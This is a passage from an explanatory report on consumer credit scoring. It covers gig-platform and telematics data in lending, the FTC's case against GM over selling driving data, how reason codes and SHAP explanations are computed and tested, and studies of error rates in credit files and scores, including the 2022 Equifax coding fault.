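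So platform data was about as good as bureau data, and the gain came from using both. The Gini coefficients are lower than VPBank's, but the two sets can't be compared because they come from different groups of borrowers. The test also doesn't show how well platform data works for people without a credit file, because KarmaLife normally required one for this loan and more than 95% of the workers had one.

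Digital earnings were the best single feature, with an AUC of 0.60. Account suspensions and driver ratings each reached 0.58, and hours logged in reached 0.57. Ratings and suspensions may partly reflect bad driving, but customers can also give low ratings for lateness or rudeness.

Anand and Murthy give several reasons for caution about such data. Many drivers work for more than one platform, so each company sees only part of their income. A ride-hailing driver who splits the week between two apps could look half as productive as someone who works the same hours on one. Ratings bunch together because platforms remove low-rated workers or send them fewer jobs. Past earnings may not predict future earnings well, because high earnings can come from exhausting hours that a driver cannot keep up, and people often leave platform work.

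### Lending through ride-hailing apps in Latin America

In early 2022, the financial news site iupana described several schemes in Latin America. In one, Uber sent its top-ranked drivers in Peru to Mibanco, a microfinance bank. Drivers signed in to the bank's website with their Uber username and password, which gave the bank access to their history on the app. Uber said it had received an average of 700 loan requests a month in the last quarter of 2021.

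Uber's Chinese rival Didi launched loans of up to about $1,450 in Mexico in October 2021, for both drivers and passengers. It invited only people who had used the app longest and most often, so an infrequent user could miss out without ever having an application refused.

Uils, an Argentine company that lent to app drivers, relied most heavily on driving records. It looked at credit bureau data but did not treat it as binding. Its chief executive, Tomás Costanzo, said driving history, meaning a driver's work record, was "the only thing we pay attention to when lending money". Uils used more than 200 variables, including time on the app, when drivers started work, the gaps between trips, passenger ratings and the number of fares paid in cash.

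Lenders reported low losses. Lana, which served gig workers in Chile, reported a default rate of 3% and approved half of its applicants. Ábaco, which made scoring software in Colombia, reported a default rate of 2% and an approval rate of 30%. These are the companies' own figures, and the default rates cover only people who got loans. Lana also required borrowers to deposit their earnings in an account with the company, so the work record was not its only protection against default.

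Some of these businesses have since changed. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lists Uils as Manda/UILS. Manda now uses language-processing software to sort transactions into categories, and its partner lenders apply fixed rules to the results, so it seems to have moved away from lending on driving history alone. KarmaLife now uses work histories and client feedback to calculate its own "KarmaScore" for payday loans. The 2022 descriptions of Uber's and Didi's schemes may also be out of date.

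Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 companies that make or use credit scores from non-traditional data. About 20% worked with data from platforms, a category that includes online shops as well as gig work. Much of the information came from companies' websites, so small companies with little online presence may be missing. They found it difficult to determine how much these scores influence final lending decisions, since banks often use them as one input among several. A platform score can thus come from outside the lender, as a FICO score does, and an applicant then has the same difficulty finding out how it affected the decision.

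### Telematics data after the loan

Moove, a company founded in Nigeria that finances cars for ride-hailing drivers, is the clearest example of a lender using telematics. According to Anand and Murthy, Moove first selects drivers by their trips, ratings and cancellation rates on apps such as Uber. It then invites them to apply, checks their backgrounds and gives them a driving test. Those who pass receive a new car and pay for it over two to four years through deductions from their app earnings.

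Sensors in the car send Moove data on speed, braking, distance and use of the vehicle. Moove's algorithms use this data to predict which borrowers may fall behind. If a driver is ill, for example, Moove may invite them to leave the car at one of its parking lots and adjust their repayments for that period.

A lender such as Moove has good reason to care about driving, because the car is both its collateral and the borrower's source of income, and a crash can destroy both. But Moove receives telematics data only after the loan decision, and the driving test is its only direct check on how an applicant drives. Moove has not published figures on how accurately its data predicts missed payments.

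### The General Motors case

The best-known sale of telematics data in the United States involved car insurance. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, set out its allegations against General Motors (GM) in its *Complaint*, issued in final form on 13 January 2026. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Dealers signed up car buyers for OnStar, GM's connected-car service, through a series of screens. One screen offered both Smart Driver, which awarded badges and gave people feedback on their driving, and unrelated alerts, such as those for tyre pressure. It had a single "accept" button for both, so buyers who wanted the alerts had to take Smart Driver too. GM did not mention on the screen that it would sell the data. It also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as a kind of vehicle-maintenance notification, and many people did not know they had joined.

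Once a driver had joined, software in the car recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seat-belt use. After each trip, it sent this data to GM with the time, location and vehicle identification number. GM had agreed in December 2016 to supply driving data to Verisk, a consumer reporting agency, and it signed a similar contract with another agency, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, in August 2019. GM also gave both agencies customers' names and addresses so they could match a car's record to a person.

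Verisk and LexisNexis compiled reports on drivers that typically covered six months. LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time, and some drivers found hundreds of entries in theirs. Insurers used the reports to refuse or cancel policies and to raise premiums. Many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer notified them of such a decision.

The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) reports that GM made about $20 million from these sales. It also announces a separate settlement with a $12.75 million penalty, subject to court approval. The two buyers wanted to build a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices. California forbids insurers to use driving data that way, and investigators concluded that the sales had not raised premiums there. In Michigan, insurers may use third-party data in their pricing models, the state's insurance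 regulator told Michigan Public (*General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years*).

GM ended its contracts with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024, after the New York Times had reported on the sales, and removed Smart Driver from its apps that June. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars GM from disclosing location or driving-behaviour data to any consumer reporting agency for five years. The FTC defines this data to include braking, speeding, hard cornering and late-night driving. Other duties last for 20 years, according to the FTC's announcement of the final order. GM must get a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or shares the data, with some exceptions, such as sharing a car's location with emergency services. It must also let drivers obtain a copy of their data and ask for its deletion.

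Trade associations for credit bureaus and insurers asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers. The FTC (2026) replied that GM's misrepresentations justified the ban, and that drivers who wanted discounts could still send data directly to their insurers through an app or a device in the car. After five years, GM may share data with consumer reporting agencies again if drivers consent. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* quotes GM as saying that the settlement went beyond existing law and included steps it had already taken.

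Neither the FTC nor the California Attorney General names a lender that used GM's data, and no public evidence shows that the data reached a loan decision. It could still have reached lenders. LexisNexis sells them other records, and GM's 2018 privacy statement listed companies that finance GM vehicles among those that might receive data with a customer's authorisation. The order's five-year ban covers only sharing with consumer reporting agencies, so GM may still send driving data directly to a lender if the driver gives express consent. The ban does not apply to other carmakers.

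### Official driving records in the United States

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits what state motor vehicle departments may release from their records, and it gives insurers much more access than it gives lenders.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on release and use of certain personal information* (2021) bars motor vehicle departments from disclosing personal information, such as a name, address or licence number, unless an exception applies. Insurers have an exception for investigating claims, preventing fraud, and deciding whom to insure and at what price, but lenders have no such exception for deciding whom to lend to.

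A lender can also use the narrower exception for ordinary businesses, which lets it check whether the personal information an applicant gave is accurate. If the information is wrong or out of date, the lender may obtain the correct version, but only to prevent fraud by the person, take legal action against them, or recover a debt or the property that secures it. A lender could check the address on the ride-hailing driver's application, for example. If the driver later moved and stopped paying, it could ask for the new address to repossess the car.

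The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) excludes accidents and driving violations from "personal information", so the Act's main prohibition does not protect them as it protects an address. State law may still restrict their release, and a document that also identifies the driver contains protected information. Anyone may obtain that protected information with the driver's written consent, so a lender that wanted driving records could put a consent clause in its application form.

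The law therefore leaves room for lenders to consider speeding tickets, but there is little sign that they do. The CFPB's list of reporting companies names only insurers and employers as buyers of driving records. Fidelity Bank did use licensing data, but to advertise car loans. Between 2000 and 2003, it bought 565,600 names and addresses from Florida's motor vehicle department for $5,656, or a cent each. James Kehoe, a Florida resident, sued the bank under the Act.

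### Unpaid fines

A traffic offence can also affect a loan through the credit file. If a driver leaves a fine unpaid, the city or court may pass the debt to a private debt collector, which may report it to the credit bureaus. The debt then appears in the driver's file as a collection account and lowers the score, whatever the offence was. A ticket paid on time creates no such entry.

In a 2015 agreement with state attorneys general, the three big US credit bureaus committed to stop including debts that did not arise from a contract or an agreement to pay, which excludes most traffic fines. Charges from private car parks and unpaid balances on toll accounts may still be included, because the driver agreed to the terms. Fines can also harm borrowers without appearing in their credit files. Some states suspend the licences of people who don't pay, so a ride-hailing driver could lose the income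 needed to repay a car loan.

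## Why can applicants rarely see how a score was made?

Suppose the lender refuses the ride-hailing driver because the false late payment has cut the driver's score from 640 to 595, below the cut-off of 620. The driver wants to know what went wrong, and four separate things stand in the way:

- The driver does not know which credit file or which score the lender used.
- The score developer treats its formula as a trade secret.
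- The lender has not seen the formula either. It receives a number and a few reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered the score.
- If the model is complex, even its developer may be unable to give a short and true account of the result.

Publishing formulas would not solve the problem of complexity, because a complex model stays complex when anyone can read it.

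### The score an applicant can buy

The score a person buys is often not the one the lender uses. The CFPB measured how much such scores differ in its *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012). Each of the three big bureaus supplied a random sample of 200,000 files, with several scores computed from each file, including a general FICO score, the first version of VantageScore, and an "educational" score that the bureaus sold mainly to consumers. The CFPB grouped people into four bands of credit quality, divided at FICO scores of 620, 680 and 740 and at the equivalent ranks on VantageScore.

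| Scores compared | Same band | One band apart | Two or more bands apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational and FICO | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Educational and VantageScore | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| FICO and VantageScore | 73% | 24% | 3% |

Between a fifth and just over a quarter of people would have misjudged their band if the lender used the other model. The true share was probably higher, because the CFPB always compared scores from the same file, while a lender may buy a score from a different bureau. The models' rankings also matched less closely among people with good scores. Default risk varies little among safe borrowers, so the models have less information to rank them by.

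The Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade association, took a more positive view in *CFPB Clears Up Consumer Confusion About Credit Scores*, arguing that all scores built on the same principles educate consumers equally well. That may be true of general lessons such as paying on time, but it doesn't help an applicant who needs to know whether their score meets a lender's cut-off. VantageScore has since replaced the version in the study, so these percentages describe an older version. The New York Fed's more recent comparison of two models suggests the problem remains.

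### How reason codes are computed

US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons if they ask, and usually do so with reason codes. For a scorecard, software compares the applicant's points on each feature with a reference, such as the average for applicants who barely passed, and ranks the features by how far the applicant falls short. It then turns the top few, usually no more than four, into standard statements.

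The next table does this for the driver with three different references. For this table, the invented scorecard gives applicants 40 points if their card balances are under 10% of their limits, and at most 30 for the age of their oldest account.

| Feature | The driver | Best possible record | Average applicant who just passed | Average applicant who just passed despite a late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
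| Late payments | −35 | +10 (45 lost) | −5 (30 lost) | −35 (none lost) |
| Card balances | +15 | +40 (25 lost) | +15 (none lost) | +30 (15 lost) |
| Oldest account | +15 | +30 (15 lost) | +10 (5 gained) | +25 (10 lost) |
| **Score, including 600 starting points** | **595** | **680** | **620** | **620** |

When the driver is compared with the best possible record, the reasons for denial are the late payment, the card balances and the age of the oldest account, in that order. When the driver is compared with the average applicant who just passed, the late payment is the only reason. Applicants who passed despite a late payment made up for it with lower balances and older accounts, so a comparison with them gives card balances and the age of the oldest account as the reasons. This last comparison leaves out the false late payment, even though it caused the denial. Both of the reasons given are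 true, so the driver has no cause to look for an error.

All three columns are calculated correctly, so the answer depends on who chooses the reference. US regulatory guidance suggests comparing refused applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

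The effect is also large in a more realistic setting. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had just passed, first chosen at random and then chosen for being the most similar. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants.

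In the most extreme case, the applicant had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random selection, late payment was by far the biggest reason, and card debt did not count against the applicant at all. Card debt became the leading reason when the comparison was with similar applicants, because all of them had paid late too but on average used only 27% of their limits.

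Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov also knew the true formula for default risk. When they replaced their model with that formula and kept the same references, the leading reason changed for only about 7% of applicants. The choice of reference therefore mattered much more than the model's errors, though the exact rates could differ in real credit files.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

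On the scorecard, a late payment costs the driver 45 points whatever else is in the file. Many machine-learning models don't work this way. Suppose another lender's model penalises a late payment more when card balances are higher, and gives these scores:

| | Balances under 10% of the limits | Balances at the driver's level |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 660 | 640 |
| One late payment | 625 | 595 |

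The driver scores 595, and a reference applicant with low balances and no late payment scores 660. It isn't obvious how to divide the 65-point gap between the balances and the late payment, because the split depends on which change comes first. Starting from the reference applicant, adding the late payment first lowers the score by 35 points, and raising the balances then lowers it by 30. Raising the balances first lowers the score by 20 points, and adding the late payment then lowers it by 45.

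The Shapley value, from game theory, is a feature's average effect over all possible orders. Here it is 40 points for the late payment and 25 for the balances, which add up to the whole gap. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, developed this approach to refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo. They showed that for a plain sum, such as a scorecard, the method gives the same answer as subtracting points.

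Calculating exact Shapley values for two features requires four scores, one for each combination, and the number doubles with each added feature. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted their features into six groups, which required 64 scores for every reference applicant. An exact calculation is impractical with hundreds of separate features, so lenders use software such as SHAP to estimate the values.

A counterfactual is the smallest change to an applicant's record that would alter the outcome. The driver needs 25 more points on the original scorecard. Removing the late payment would add 45, and cutting the card balances to under 10% of the limits would add 25.

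Nair and colleagues point out that applicants can change some features more easily than others, so a lender might search only among the easier ones. That search would skip the late payment, because nobody can undo a missed payment, and the lender would advise the driver to pay down the cards. The advice would work, but the driver would be paying off debt to make up for the card issuer's mistake, which would stay in the file.

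### "Credit score too low"

All of these methods need access to the model, and a lender that buys an outside score can inspect only its own part of the calculation. In the simple lender's model described earlier, the driver's result is lower than that of an applicant with the same income and an outside score of 640, and the outside score accounts for the whole difference.

The lender's software therefore gives the reason "credit score too low". This is accurate, and any check against the lender's own model would confirm it, but it doesn't reveal the false late payment.

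The developer of an outside score can see how it is calculated, and its reason codes are more specific. LexisNexis Risk Solutions publishes explanations of the codes for its Attract score, which insurers use to predict claims from people's credit files. One code covers payments at least 30 days late on vehicle-related accounts, such as those with tyre dealers and service stations. Someone who receives this code knows what kind of record to look for, but not which account or month.

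A credit score developer sells the same score to many lenders, who use different cut-offs. The reason codes supplied with the score can therefore show why it isn't higher, but not why a particular lender refused the loan.

### Do the explanations match the models?

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools in a joint project by FinRegLab and Stanford University researchers. They trained models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom one of the models would refuse. They then used tools from five companies and four set-ups of open-source software to identify the four features that best explained each refusal.

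The researchers checked the answers in two ways. First, they found the applicant most similar to the refused one on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. Second, they improved the refused applicant's four features and checked whether the model now approved the application.

| How the tool chose four features | Lookalikes approved: logistic model | Lookalikes approved: complex models | Applicants approved after the change: logistic model | Applicants approved after the change: complex models |
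|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values that raised predicted risk | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| At random | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

LIME fits a simple straight-line model to the complex model's behaviour near one applicant. For complex models, LIME did little better than chance at finding features that mattered, while the best SHAP tools clearly found them. Even with those tools, improving all four features given as reasons would have got only about one rejected applicant in eight approved. In a model with hundreds of features, each has a small effect, so a notice with four reasons leaves out most of what the model used.

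Tools also gave different reasons for the same refusal. When a complex model refused an applicant, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of the four features they each listed, and two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Some of the difference came from near-duplicate features, such as two measures of monthly balances. Grouping features more broadly, as lenders do when they write reason codes, raised the SHAP tools' overlap to between 2.1 and 3.1 out of four, depending on the grouping.

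The credit bureau had hidden the features' exact names, so the researchers couldn't test how lenders turn features into reason codes. Applicants see only those codes, so the wording of real notices could lose more information than the study measured.

For the logistic model, LIME did worse than SHAP in the test with lookalikes but better in the test where the researchers improved the features, so the better tool depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three other common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

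In the driver's case, for example, suppose a model counts the false late payment twice, through two overlapping features, and either one is enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only one of them passes a test of whether the named feature is sufficient for the refusal, but fails a test of whether removing that feature changes the result, because the other still leads to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose a test based on the explanation's purpose. If the purpose is to find errors, a good explanation would lead the driver to the record behind both features.

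### Can applicants understand and use the reasons?

The FinRegLab and Stanford researchers also asked companies to suggest changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic model, the suggestions succeeded for 80% of applicants, with an average of eight changes each. For one complex model built from decision trees, they succeeded for 36%, with an average of 62 changes. For a complex neural network, the figures were 27% and 137 changes.

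One tool found changes that would get 98% of applicants past the decision-tree model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person, too many to be useful as advice. For every type of model, at least a quarter of the suggested changes were also unrealistic, falling outside the range observed in real files over a year.

A short list of reasons can also mislead applicants about how much they need to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines refusals of government benefits and computer access, points out that someone with three disqualifying problems may be told about only one, fix it, reapply and be refused again. It recommends that benefit agencies name every reason, or at least tell applicants that more than one applies. Similarly, a credit applicant who falls far below a cut-off may fix the leading reason and still not reach it.

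People may also misread an accurate explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people and ran an online experiment with 316 others. The study used FICO's home-equity data but presented the task as a request for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw SHAP values, counterfactuals, and curves showing how the prediction would change as one feature changed.

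Interviewees generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they looked for something it did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, someone who sees that a feature counted against an applicant may wrongly conclude that increasing that feature's value would help. More explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes.

In an online experiment, Xuan and colleagues tested a chatbot that pointed out what people could not conclude from an explanation and then supplied the missing information. The chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Participants judged a hypothetical application, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would help anyone get a loan.

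### The case for secrecy

Score developers have a commercial reason to keep their formulas secret, because competitors could copy them. Blattner and colleagues report that lenders also use broad reason codes partly to avoid revealing competitively sensitive details of how they assess applicants. Courts in the European Union have had to weigh such trade secrets against applicants' right to an explanation.

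The other argument is that applicants could game the score, which means raising it without becoming safer borrowers. An applicant who owes $2,500 on cards with a total limit of $10,000 could open another card with a $16,000 limit and leave it unused. The balance would fall from 25% of the total limit to just under 10%. On the invented scorecard, this would add 25 points, although the applicant would owe as much as before. (A real scorecard might take points off for the new account.) If many people did this, card balances would become a worse predictor of default, and careful borrowers would lose some of the benefit of their low balances.

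Developers already publish some of the information needed to game a score. LexisNexis's Attract explanations list the factors that affect the score, usually say whether a higher or lower value is better, and give some exact thresholds. For example, one factor counts accounts with balances of at least 75% of the limit. LexisNexis does not publish the points for each factor, but it evidently thinks it can reveal this much and still sell the score. The CFPB also reported in 2012 that, according to FICO, each additional inquiry lowers a FICO score by fewer than five points.

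Many of the published factors are hard to manipulate. Late payments stay in a credit file for seven years, and borrowers can't make their accounts older than they are. Paying off a card raises a score, but it also reduces the borrower's debt. The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is stronger for factors that people can change easily, such as the number and type of their accounts.

Secrecy can also hide rules that applicants would never guess. A long history with department store accounts lowers the Attract score. LexisNexis's only advice is that the score may improve once the account disappears from the file, and it warns that changes that improve this score could lower another, such as a mortgage or car loan score.

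Some researchers have published scorecards that list every threshold and point value. One is the small *FasterRisk* model built on FICO's home-equity data. But these are research models, so they can't show how borrowers would behave if lenders relied on a public formula.

Neither argument is a good reason to withhold the record that led to a refusal. Knowing that a particular card issuer had reported a late payment in March would not let a competitor rebuild the formula or let the driver disguise a real risk. A dishonest applicant might dispute a true record, hoping nobody checks it, but anyone with a copy of their credit file can already try that.

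## How often are credit files and driving records wrong?

The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) found that about one in five of the 1,001 Americans who checked their credit reports had a credit bureau change an item after a dispute. About one in twenty had mistakes large enough to make a car loan more expensive. These figures count different things, which is also a main reason other published error rates range from under 1% to almost 80%.

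A credit score can be misleading even when the file is correct. The bureau can compute the score wrongly, or a correctly computed score can poorly predict how a particular person will repay. Researchers know much less about errors in driving data than in credit files.

### What counts as an error

If the ride-hailing driver's file names the wrong employer, the driver's score stays the same because FICO scores ignore employment. A late payment recorded by mistake lowers the score, but it changes the loan only if the score falls below the cut-off or into a more expensive row of a price table. A survey that counts every wrong item will therefore find far more errors than one that counts only those that change a loan.

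The consumer group US PIRG counted mistakes of every kind and reported in 2004 that 79% of the credit reports in its survey contained at least one. A much lower figure comes from a 1992 study of refused applicants, which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen conducted for the bureaus' trade association. In that study, 8% of refused applicants asked for a copy of their report, and 3% of those who received one had the refusal reversed, or 0.24% of all refused applicants. That figure leaves out everyone who had a damaging mistake in their report but never looked at it.

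In 2000, Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, had a small number of its staff check their credit reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2003 that such surveys were of limited value for measuring how often errors occur. Their samples did not represent the population, and they counted any inaccuracy, regardless of its effect.

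Studies that rely on volunteers can overstate the error rate because people who suspect a mistake have more reason to take part. If 10% of people have an error in their file, and they are four times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, about 31% of the volunteers will have an error. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 31%.

### The FTC's study of 1,001 people

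The FTC tried to avoid these problems by selecting people at random from those with files at the three big bureaus and inviting them by post. A trained researcher helped each participant look for mistakes in their reports. The study focused on what the FTC calls potentially material errors, meaning suspected mistakes in the kinds of information used to calculate scores, such as late payments and debts in collection.

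Participants disputed these items with the bureaus, and FICO recalculated each score as if the participant were right about everything. After at least eight weeks, the researchers ordered new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. If a bureau had made all the requested changes, the recalculated score needed no revision. If it had made only some, FICO calculated another score that reflected just those changes.

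| Result | People (out of 1,001) | Credit reports (out of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant disputed a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed at least one item | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score rose enough to reach a cheaper tier for car loans | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

For more than half of the 129 people whose scores changed after corrections, the largest change was less than 20 points. According to the FTC's announcement of the results, about one participant in 20 saw a change of more than 25 points on at least one report, and one in 250 saw a change of more than 100. The driver's loss of 45 points to one false late payment is therefore unusually large. Corrections can also lower a score, as happened with 16 of the 211 scores that changed.

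Participants suspected 708 mistakes in their account records, and the bureaus changed 395 of them. Participants also suspected 502 mistakes in records of debts in collection, and the bureaus changed 267. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official who presented the study to a Senate subcommittee, gave incorrect balances and late payments as typical account errors.

Some mistakes start with the furnisher, as the driver's does. Others happen when a bureau attaches a correct record to the wrong person's file. Social Security numbers would make matching easy, but furnishers often omit or mistype them. Bureaus therefore accept some records whose number does not match if the name, address and other details match well enough. This keeps a typing mistake from splitting one person's history across two files, but it can also mix two people's histories in one file.

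#### Did the bureaus confirm real errors?

The FTC treated a change by the bureau as confirmation of an error, a practical but imperfect rule. If a furnisher cannot confirm that an account exists, the bureau deletes it, even if the record was true. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) point out in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* that some furnishers also change any record a customer disputes, whatever their own files show. Both practices make the confirmed error rate too high.

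But a refusal to change a record doesn't prove that the record is right. Of the 262 people who filed disputes, 56 got no changes and 109 got only some. If the participants were right about everything, 363 reports would have had a different score, instead of 211. The FTC therefore gives a range, from the 9.7% of participants who had every disputed item changed to the 21% who had at least one changed. Even the 21% figure would be too low if the 56 people who got no changes were right.

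In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up survey of 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to stop disputing it. Their continued belief is weak evidence of an error, but the 37 who changed their minds show that some of the original suspicions were mistaken. The FTC also checked whether negative items reappeared after bureaus removed them, and found two cases, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed.

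#### What the study missed

The study provides little evidence about errors that help borrowers, because participants mostly disputed negative items, and someone whose file omits a real default has no reason to mention it. It also did not measure how often a bureau sends a lender the wrong person's report, because participants were checking their own reports.

Only 3.9% of the people the FTC invited took part. The FTC found them similar to those who did not respond on most of the factors that affect credit scores, so it expects any bias to be modest. Inviting people at random limits the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, but the comparison cannot rule out that people who suspected an error were more likely to accept.

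The results are also old. Since the study, the bureaus have removed civil judgments, smaller medical debts and many tax liens from their files, all of which could contain errors. Newer kinds of data, such as rent payments, introduce other errors. The 2012 rates may therefore be too high or too low for today's files. Complaint counts cannot show which, because they depend on who chooses to complain.

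### Why an industry-funded study found fewer serious errors

The Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group, published a similar study in 2011. CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, calls the study independent, but the FTC notes that CDIA funded it. PERC found that corrections moved 0.5% of credit reports into a better credit tier, about a tenth of the FTC's 5.2%.

Much of this gap arises because the FTC's 5.2% is a share of people, while PERC's 0.5% is a share of reports. Turner and colleagues, who work for PERC, give the example of ten people who each check three reports. If two of them each find an error in one report, 20% of the people have an error but only 6.7% of the reports do. Counted by report, the FTC's figure falls to 2.2%.

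PERC's participants also disputed fewer of the mistakes they suspected than the FTC's participants did. They had a guidebook, while the FTC's participants had a researcher going through the reports with them. PERC's participants suspected mistakes in about 19% of reports but filed disputes over only about 13%. Turner and colleagues estimated what would have happened if those who suspected mistakes but didn't dispute them had also filed disputes, with the same rate of success.

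| Share of credit reports | FTC | PERC, as measured | PERC, if everyone had disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase in score | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Increase of 25 points or more | 2% | Just under 1% | 1.9% |
| Move to a better tier | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

With this adjustment, the two studies almost agree on how often scores rise. But the adjustment may be generous, because people may have skipped disputes they expected to lose.

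The tenfold gap in the headline figures thus breaks down into a factor of about 2.4 from counting reports instead of people, another 2.4 from the missing disputes, and 1.8 that neither explains. Sampling is one likely cause of the remainder. PERC recruited 2,338 people from a market research firm's panel and matched them to the population by age, income, race, marital status and gender, but not by credit score, and ended up with too many people with high scores. The FTC chose its sample to match the national spread of scores. The studies also used different scores (VantageScore for PERC, FICO for the FTC) and different tiers, so their tier figures would probably differ somewhat even for the same people.

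The error rate that matters to an applicant depends on which reports the lender buys. A lender that orders one report may get the one with the error or miss it. A mortgage lender that uses the middle of three scores partly protects the applicant against an error in a single file. In the FTC's data, 4.1% of people had a score change of at least 30 points on one or more reports, but only 1.6% had an average change of that size across all three.

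Per-person error rates also rise as bureaus collect more data. If ten furnishers each make a mistake in 1% of their records, almost 10% of people with one record from each will have at least one mistake. Adding rent payments to credit files could therefore increase the share of people with an error even if landlords were as accurate as banks. It could still help borrowers overall, because each record would make up a smaller part of the file.

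### A correct file with the wrong score

All of these studies looked for false records, so they would not have detected the fault at Equifax in March 2022, when the bureau miscalculated scores from files that were unaffected.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) states that on 17 March, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores. Some scoring models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. The fault lasted until 8 April according to the order, or 6 April according to Equifax (2022). Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the bureau's findings.

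The invented scorecard shows how a wrong date can change a score. Suppose the driver was late paying a card bill in January 2020. By 20 March 2022 that was 26 months ago, so it no longer counts as a late payment in the past two years, and the driver scores 640. If the software still uses 20 March 2021 as the current date, the late payment is only 14 months old, and the driver loses 45 points and scores 595. This is only an illustration, because the order does not give the date that Equifax's software used.

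The driver could not have found this fault by reading the credit report. The report would correctly show a late payment in January 2020, so a dispute over that payment would rightly fail. The lender would see a normal-looking score and a plausible reason code about late payments.

More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax said in August 2022 that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. The 139,000 and 300,000 figures are compatible because a shift can go up as well as down. U.S. senators cited early reports that the fault may have affected about 12% of scores, which may include much smaller changes.

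It is unclear how many people lost a loan or paid more. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have received worse terms. In response to press reports at the time, Equifax said that a change in score did not necessarily change a lender's decision. This is true for the same reason that many file errors make no difference to a loan. By that summer Equifax had notified lenders and insurers, and it offered to reimburse lenders for interest rate adjustments, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

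In the same month, another coding fault at Equifax did put errors in credit files. It duplicated some disputed debts in collection, affecting 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found another 10,000, dating back as far as January 2020. Anyone affected could have seen the extra debt in their report.

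The miscalculated scores probably affected far fewer people than file errors do. In the FTC's study, one person in 20 had file errors worth more than 25 points on at least one report. At that rate, about 10 million of the 200 million people with files would have such errors. This comparison is rough because Equifax counted only people whose scores it calculated during three weeks. One known fault also isn't enough to estimate how often scores are miscalculated, especially since neither applicants nor lenders can easily notice these errors.

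### A correct score that predicts badly

Even if the file and the calculation are right, a score is only an estimate. Two people with the same score can have very different chances of repaying, and a model is less able to tell them apart when their files contain little. Statisticians call the gap between the estimate and the true risk "noise." In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how noisy US credit scores are and whose scores are noisiest.

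They used TransUnion's records on 50 million anonymised people from 2009 to 2017, combined with property records and a marketing database. This let them compare mortgage applicants' VantageScore 3.0 scores with what happened over the next 24 months. They inferred applicants' race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and used the bureau's income estimates.

Because nobody can observe how refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage, Blattner and Nelson looked at the applicants' other debts. Most had a credit card, a car loan or a home-equity credit line, so the economists counted a default if someone fell at least 90 days behind on one of these. Among people who got a mortgage, this measure was strongly related to default on the mortgage itself.

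Scores predicted default less well for disadvantaged groups. The AUC, which measures how well a score separates people who repay from people who default, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else. These gaps mean that the scores ranked people within those groups less accurately, but they do not show that the scores were too low for either group as a whole.

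#### How noise can lead to a refusal

Blattner and Nelson's model of lending treats a score as the applicant's true risk plus random noise. A lender that knows how noisy a score is should trust a noisy one less and rely more on the average applicant. If the score is its only information, its best estimate is:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average score

w = V ÷ (V + N)

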